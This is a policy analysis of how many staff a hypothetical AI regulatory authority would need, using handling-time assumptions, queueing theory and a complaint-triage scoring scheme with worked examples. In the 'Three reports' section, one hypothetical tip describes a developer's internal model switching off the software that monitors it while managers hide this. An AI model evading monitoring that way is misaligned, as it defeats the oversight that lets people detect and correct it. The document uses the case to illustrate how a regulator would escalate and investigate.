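| s, hours to screen one | 0.5 | Assumption |
| r, share reviewed | 10% | Assumption |
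| v, hours per review | 12 | Assumption |
| i, share investigated | 1% | Assumption |
| w, hours per investigation | 400 | Assumption |
| H, productive hours per person a year | 1,500 | Rounded from the US nuclear regulator's 1,481 |
| b, share of those hours that managers book | 80% | Assumption |

The only sourced figure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It excludes leave, illness, public holidays, training and general administration. The previous year's figure was 1,507.

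| Step | Cases | Hours each | Total hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Review | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 21% |
| Investigation | 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 70% |
| **Total** | | | **57,000** | |

The 57,000 hours of work require 38 full-time equivalents at 1,500 hours each. If managers book only 80 percent of people's time, the authority needs 47.5, or about 48.

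Using the German bill's working year of 1,600 hours would give 45 staff instead of 48. The audit courts also let planners add 10 to 15 percent to handling times for interruptions such as computer faults and staff meetings, which would raise the 48 to between 52 and 55. Planners should add this only if their handling times leave out interruptions, and some of it may overlap with the administrative work that the American figure already excludes.

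### Which inputs matter most

| Change to the base case | Total hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57,000 | 48 |
| 10,000 more complaints, none needing more than screening | 62,000 | 52 |
| 10,000 more complaints of the usual mix | 114,000 | 95 |
| Screening takes an hour | 62,000 | 52 |
| 20% reviewed | 69,000 | 58 |
| 2% investigated | 97,000 | 81 |
| Investigations take 200 hours | 37,000 | 31 |
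| Investigations take 800 hours | 97,000 | 81 |

A flood of minor complaints written with chatbots would require only about four more staff, provided that staff screen them quickly. Software that halved screening time would reduce the number of staff needed by about two. If the authority cut the time spent on each investigation by a quarter, for example by using standard tests and document requests, it would need eight fewer staff.

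The 400-hour estimate therefore needs the most care. If a planner asks experienced investigators how long a case usually takes, their answer will probably be below the average, because a case can overrun by far more than it can finish early. For tasks of varying difficulty, the audit courts suggest asking for an optimistic, a normal and a pessimistic figure. The usual formula for combining them counts the normal figure four times. With 150, 400 and 1,250 hours, the average is (150 + 4 × 400 + 1,250) ÷ 6 = 500 hours, and the authority needs 56 people instead of 48.

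Figures from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, provide an outside check on the shorter steps. In *Data protection complaint handling approach* (2025), the ICO expected to close 41,900 complaints in the year to March 2026 under its old method, and calculated that it could have closed 51,400 with triage. To close the extra 9,500 without triage, it would have needed 29 more full-time equivalent staff. That is about 330 complaints per person, or 4.6 hours per complaint.

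The base case allows only 1.7 hours per complaint for screening and review together. These are the right stages to compare with the ICO's work, because most of its cases end in advice and the rest in informal action. At 4.6 hours per complaint, with investigations unchanged, the imaginary authority would need 71 people. Unlike the ICO, an AI authority does not have to give every complainant an outcome, so 1.7 hours may be achievable unless it promises everyone an individual answer.

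### Adding developers and inspections

The low, middle and high cases assume 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 complaints a year, and 200, 400 and 600 hours per investigation. For each of the ten developers, the authority assigns one, two or four specialists and carries out the same number of model evaluations a year, each taking 140 working days. It also makes 10, 20 or 50 planned inspections, each taking one person half a year. Managers can schedule more of inspectors' time, here 90 percent, because the authority chooses the inspection dates.

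| Staff, rounded to whole people | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 15 | 48 | 128 |
| Specialists assigned to developers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Model evaluations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Urgent inbox, one person every day of the year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Planned inspections | 6 | 11 | 28 |
| **Total** | **41** | **97** | **230** |

Every number behind this table except the 1,500 productive hours is an assumption, so the middle column is not a forecast. A national authority with no large developers to supervise could drop the specialists and evaluations, which would leave 61 people in the middle case.

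About half of the 97 posts depend more on policy than on demand. A legislature that wants each developer's models tested twice a year and 20 companies inspected can fund those posts without knowing how many people will complain. It could fund the complaints team one year at a time until it has real figures on complaints.

The German audit courts accept a fixed number of posts for work that someone must always be there to do, such as running a switchboard, if managers check whether the staff have time for other tasks. The urgent inbox is this kind of work. The courts are stricter about new tasks and want an estimate based on existing data, followed by a check after a reasonable time. The specialists assigned to developers should therefore record their hours from the start, or the authority will struggle to justify their posts.

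The table leaves out support staff. The German bill has about three support posts for every ten specialists, a ratio that would raise the middle case from 97 to about 126. The bill's text, as published by the Bundestag, puts direct staff costs for the Federal Network Agency's specialist tasks at €3.678 million a year, or about €111,000 per post. At that rate the 97 specialists would cost about €10.7 million a year, but salaries are only part of the total cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges most companies $337 an hour for its staff's time. Its reduced rate for developers of advanced reactors, which covers only the salaries and benefits of its reactor safety staff, is $154.

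### Why some time has to stay free

A finance ministry may ask why it should pay for 48 people to do the work of 38. The audit courts say that idle time between tasks does not justify the allowance for interruptions, so the authority has to justify its reserve separately, which it can do with queueing theory.

The most useful result from queueing theory is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of cases in a system equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that this is because anyone who adds to the length of a queue also adds to the time spent waiting in it. The law holds whatever order staff handle cases in, and it holds for each class of case separately. If an authority receives 10,000 complaints a year and has 1,200 open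 on average, a complaint stays open for an average of 0.12 years, or about six weeks. The authority cannot promise an average of three weeks unless it halves the number of open complaints.

The same arithmetic roughly fits the ICO's experience. Its open cases rose from 9,168 to 15,810 in the year to March 2025. It received 42,315 cases that year, so it must have closed about 35,700. At that pace, the open cases would have taken 23 weeks to clear. The ICO reported that complainants were waiting about 26 weeks on average. The share of complainants who got a response within 90 days fell from 85 percent to 30 percent in one year.

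Little's law also helps to explain why delays grow so sharply when staff are nearly fully booked. Suppose an authority has one biology specialist, who needs three days on average to assess a report. Reports arrive at random and she takes them in order. A new report has to wait for those ahead of it and then needs three days of its own. If L is the average number of reports on her desk, the average time T from arrival to completion is

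T = 3 × L + 3

By Little's law, L is the arrival rate multiplied by T. The arrival rate multiplied by three days is her load, ρ, the share of her time that reports take up. So T = ρ × T + 3, which gives

T = 3 ÷ (1 − ρ)

| Load | Time in the system, as a multiple of handling time | Working days for a three-day report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 15 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 |
| 95% | 20 | 60 |

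An authority that raises its load from 80 to 95 percent needs 16 percent fewer staff, but everyone waits four times as long. Delay also creates more work. The ICO received more requests to speed up cases and more complaints about slowness, and staff who answered them had less time for the original complaints.

These multiples apply to one person working alone, in the simplest model, where most cases are short and a few are very long. Larger teams can be busier without causing long waits. With 20 interchangeable case handlers at 90 percent load, a new case waits an average of 0.28 handling times before someone starts on it, compared with nine for a single specialist at the same load. Managers can therefore schedule a large screening team at 90 percent load, but should leave a sole expert on biological weapons far more free time, or train a second one. The 80 percent in the formula is a compromise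 between the two.

Waits also grow when short and long cases share a queue. The average complaint in the base case takes 5.7 hours, but one in a hundred takes over 400. If one person at 80 percent load finished each complaint before opening the next, a new complaint would wait about 600 working hours before anyone read it. With the simplest model's spread of handling times, the wait would be only 23 hours. Screening should therefore have its own staff, or at least a fixed time each day when investigators put their cases aside to do it.

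### What priorities do to the rest

Triage changes how long each class of case waits. *The M/G/1 priority system*, a chapter on queues in which some jobs go first, gives a formula for the average wait in each class when staff finish the case they are on before turning to a more urgent one. The table applies the formula to one case handler whose cases take a day each on average. Urgent cases fill 10 percent of her time, important ones 30 percent, and routine ones 40 percent, rising to 55 percent after a surge.

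| Average wait before work starts, in days | Load of 80% | Load of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, if taken in order of arrival | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Urgent | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Important | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Routine | 6.7 | 31.7 |

Priorities protect urgent cases almost completely from the surge and shift nearly all of the delay to routine cases. The chapter also proves a conservation law, which says that the average waits of all classes, each weighted by the work that class brings, add up to the same total under any order of service that ignores how long cases will take. An authority that speeds up one class by changing such an order therefore always slows another.

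If staff take the shortest cases first, the average wait at 95 percent load falls from 19 days to about 5. More than 95 percent of cases wait less than they would if taken in order of arrival, but a case that needs ten days of work waits 373 days. Serious and complicated cases are likely to be among the long ones, and a target such as the ICO's, to answer 80 percent of complaints within 90 days, gives managers a reason to leave them until last. An authority should therefore set a separate target for its most serious cases.

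### A triage procedure

Until 2026 the ICO handled most complaints in the order they arrived. It had no triage team, and staff flagged serious cases informally. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that case officers now have more freedom to archive lower-risk complaints. The criteria in the ICO's *Data protection framework* include the level of harm, the number of people affected and whether a closer look would significantly improve the organisation's practices. Officers use their judgement to weigh these criteria and don't assign points. An AI authority could build on this approach as follows.

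*Immediate escalation.* Whoever opens a report first checks it against a short list of events that need a specialist the same day, such as a death linked to a chatbot or the theft of a frontier model. These reports go straight to a specialist without being scored. Incident reports with a legal deadline also skip the queue.

*Grouping.* Staff then look for earlier reports of the same fault in the same product and attach the new one to that file. From then on they score the fault rather than each report. The ICO briefly reviews any organisation that draws 12 complaints within a month. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but treats products unequally. A product that normally draws eight complaints a month will reach 12 by chance about one month in nine, while another could jump from one to ten without triggering a review. An AI authority could also review any product whose monthly complaints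 have tripled and number at least five.

*Scoring.* Staff give each fault 0 to 3 points on four questions.

| Points | How bad is it for each person? | How many people a year? | Can anyone undo it? | What difference would action make? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance | 1 | Yes, at once | None |
| 1 | Small loss | 2 to 100 | Yes, with effort | A little |
| 2 | Loss of a job, loan or benefit | 101 to 10,000 | Only in part | The harm would end much sooner |
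| 3 | Death or serious injury | Over 10,000 | No | The harm would probably continue without it |

score = (severity + reach + irreversibility) × difference

The highest possible score is 27. The formula multiplies by the last answer because investigating even a terrible harm is a poor use of an investigator's time if the authority cannot affect it. "Difference" has to include the effect on other companies, because otherwise a company could avoid every penalty by correcting its fault just before the authority contacted it.

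The base case provides for 1,000 reviews and 100 investigations a year, or about 19 reviews and two investigations a week. Each week, staff review the 19 cases with the highest scores and investigate the two strongest. They review every case that scores 18 or more, even in weeks when there are more than 19 of them. The authority records the remaining complaints, sends a standard reply and closes them, which is more honest than leaving people waiting for a review that may never happen.

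To check the screening, a second person rereads 900 of the roughly 9,000 rejected complaints, chosen at random, and case handlers fully review another 50. This takes 1,050 hours, or about one more person with the reserve included. The rereading catches scoring mistakes, and the full reviews can uncover facts that the complainant left out. The authority should still test its screeners on known serious cases, since a random sample can easily miss rare but serious cases.

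Complaints must not use up the inspectors' time. In the middle case, 10,000 extra minor complaints would take up the time of four of the 11 inspectors, and the authority would have to drop seven of its 20 planned inspections. If the extra complaints were the usual mix rather than all minor, all 11 inspectors could do less than a quarter of the work. The authority should instead respond to a surge by raising the score needed for a review, and should move inspectors only for an event on the immediate list.

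### Three reports

In 2028 an engineer at a large developer sends a two-sentence anonymous tip reporting that a model the company uses internally has been switching off the software that monitors it, and that managers have decided to tell nobody. Evading safety controls is on the immediate list, so the specialist assigned to that developer reads the tip the same day. She asks the company for a record of every monitoring failure in the past three months, because asking only about this event might expose the engineer. If the record shows ordinary maintenance, she ends the escalation and the tip gets a score like any other. If it shows that the model switched off the software, a named manager has two days to open a case or explain in writing why not.

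The same week, 300 people complain about a telephone company's chatbot, which told them they could cancel their contracts for free. The company has already corrected the chatbot and promised refunds. At half an hour each, these complaints would take 150 hours, or about five weeks of one person's productive time. Once staff recognise the pattern, they need perhaps five minutes per letter to confirm that it belongs to the group and send the standard reply, or 25 hours in total. About 4,000 customers were affected, so the fault scores (1 + 2 + 0) × 1 = 3. Staff phone ten complainants to ask whether the money has arrived. If it hasn't, the score rises to (1 + 2 + 1) × 3 = 12, and the case may well get a review.

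The last report is a single letter from a woman who changed her surname when she married and was then refused a loan. A bank employee told her that the scoring software could find no credit history for her. Twelve lenders use the same software, so several thousand people a year could have this problem without knowing why they were refused. The fault scores (2 + 2 + 2) × 3 = 18. The number of people is a guess, but even if staff have overestimated both the reach and the difference by a point, the score would be (2 + 1 + 2) × 2 = 10. A case handler spends 12 hours on it, mainly asking the maker how the software matches names and how often it rejects people whose names have changed. If the answers are bad, the case takes one of that week's two investigation places.

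An authority that ranked reports by the number of letters would have started with the telephone company.

### Objections to scoring

The points look more exact than they are. One death scores 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 before the last multiplication, the same as small losses that 20,000 people can recover only in part (1 + 3 + 2). Some people will find that absurd, and no formula can settle how to weigh a death against many small losses. The authority can reduce the problem by keeping deaths on the immediate list and by rescoring a month's cases with different weights. If a case moves in and out of the top 19 as the weights change, an experienced member of staff should decide whether it belongs there.

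Scoring by reach can also neglect small groups. A fault that affects 80 blind users will usually score lower than one that mildly affects 20,000 other people. The ICO asks whether a problem affects people who need extra support to protect themselves, and whether people have any practical alternative to dealing with the organisation. An AI authority could add a point if the first answer is yes and another if the second is no. It should also telephone people whose letters are confused but alarming, because scoring written complaints favours people who write well. The ICO warns that it may do no more than record a complaint that lacks the necessary information.

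A more basic objection is that complainants ask for help and get only a reference number. When the ICO consulted on its plan, some respondents thought it would no longer fulfil its legal duties or investigate complaints adequately. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that the ICO has broad discretion over how far to investigate, and Article 85 gives AI authorities at least as much, but legal discretion will not satisfy someone with a real grievance. The ICO lets complainants ask for a review of its decision. It rejected an option to remove this right for complaints it only records, partly because of the risk. If 5 percent of the 9,000 rejected complainants asked for a review and each review took three hours, the authority would need only about one more person.

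There is little evidence yet that the British scheme works. The 23 percent gain in closed cases is the ICO's own forecast, based partly on tests, and some of it comes from investigating less. Even with triage, the ICO expected to close 3,600 fewer complaints than it received. Critics also doubt that the ICO acts on the serious problems it identifies. According to Computer Weekly, they accused it in April 2026 of delaying a decision on whether to investigate the Home Office's electronic visa system.

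Triage can also hide a shortage of staff. If complaints grow and the number of reviews stays at 19 a week, the score needed for a review rises, and the authority drops cases it would have reviewed a year earlier. Nobody outside will notice, because there is no backlog. The authority should therefore publish, each quarter, the lowest score that earned a review and the number of cases scoring 18 or more that it reviewed but had no staff to investigate. Each investigation takes 400 hours and managers book 80 percent of people's time, so every three such cases a year are a reason to hire one more investigator.
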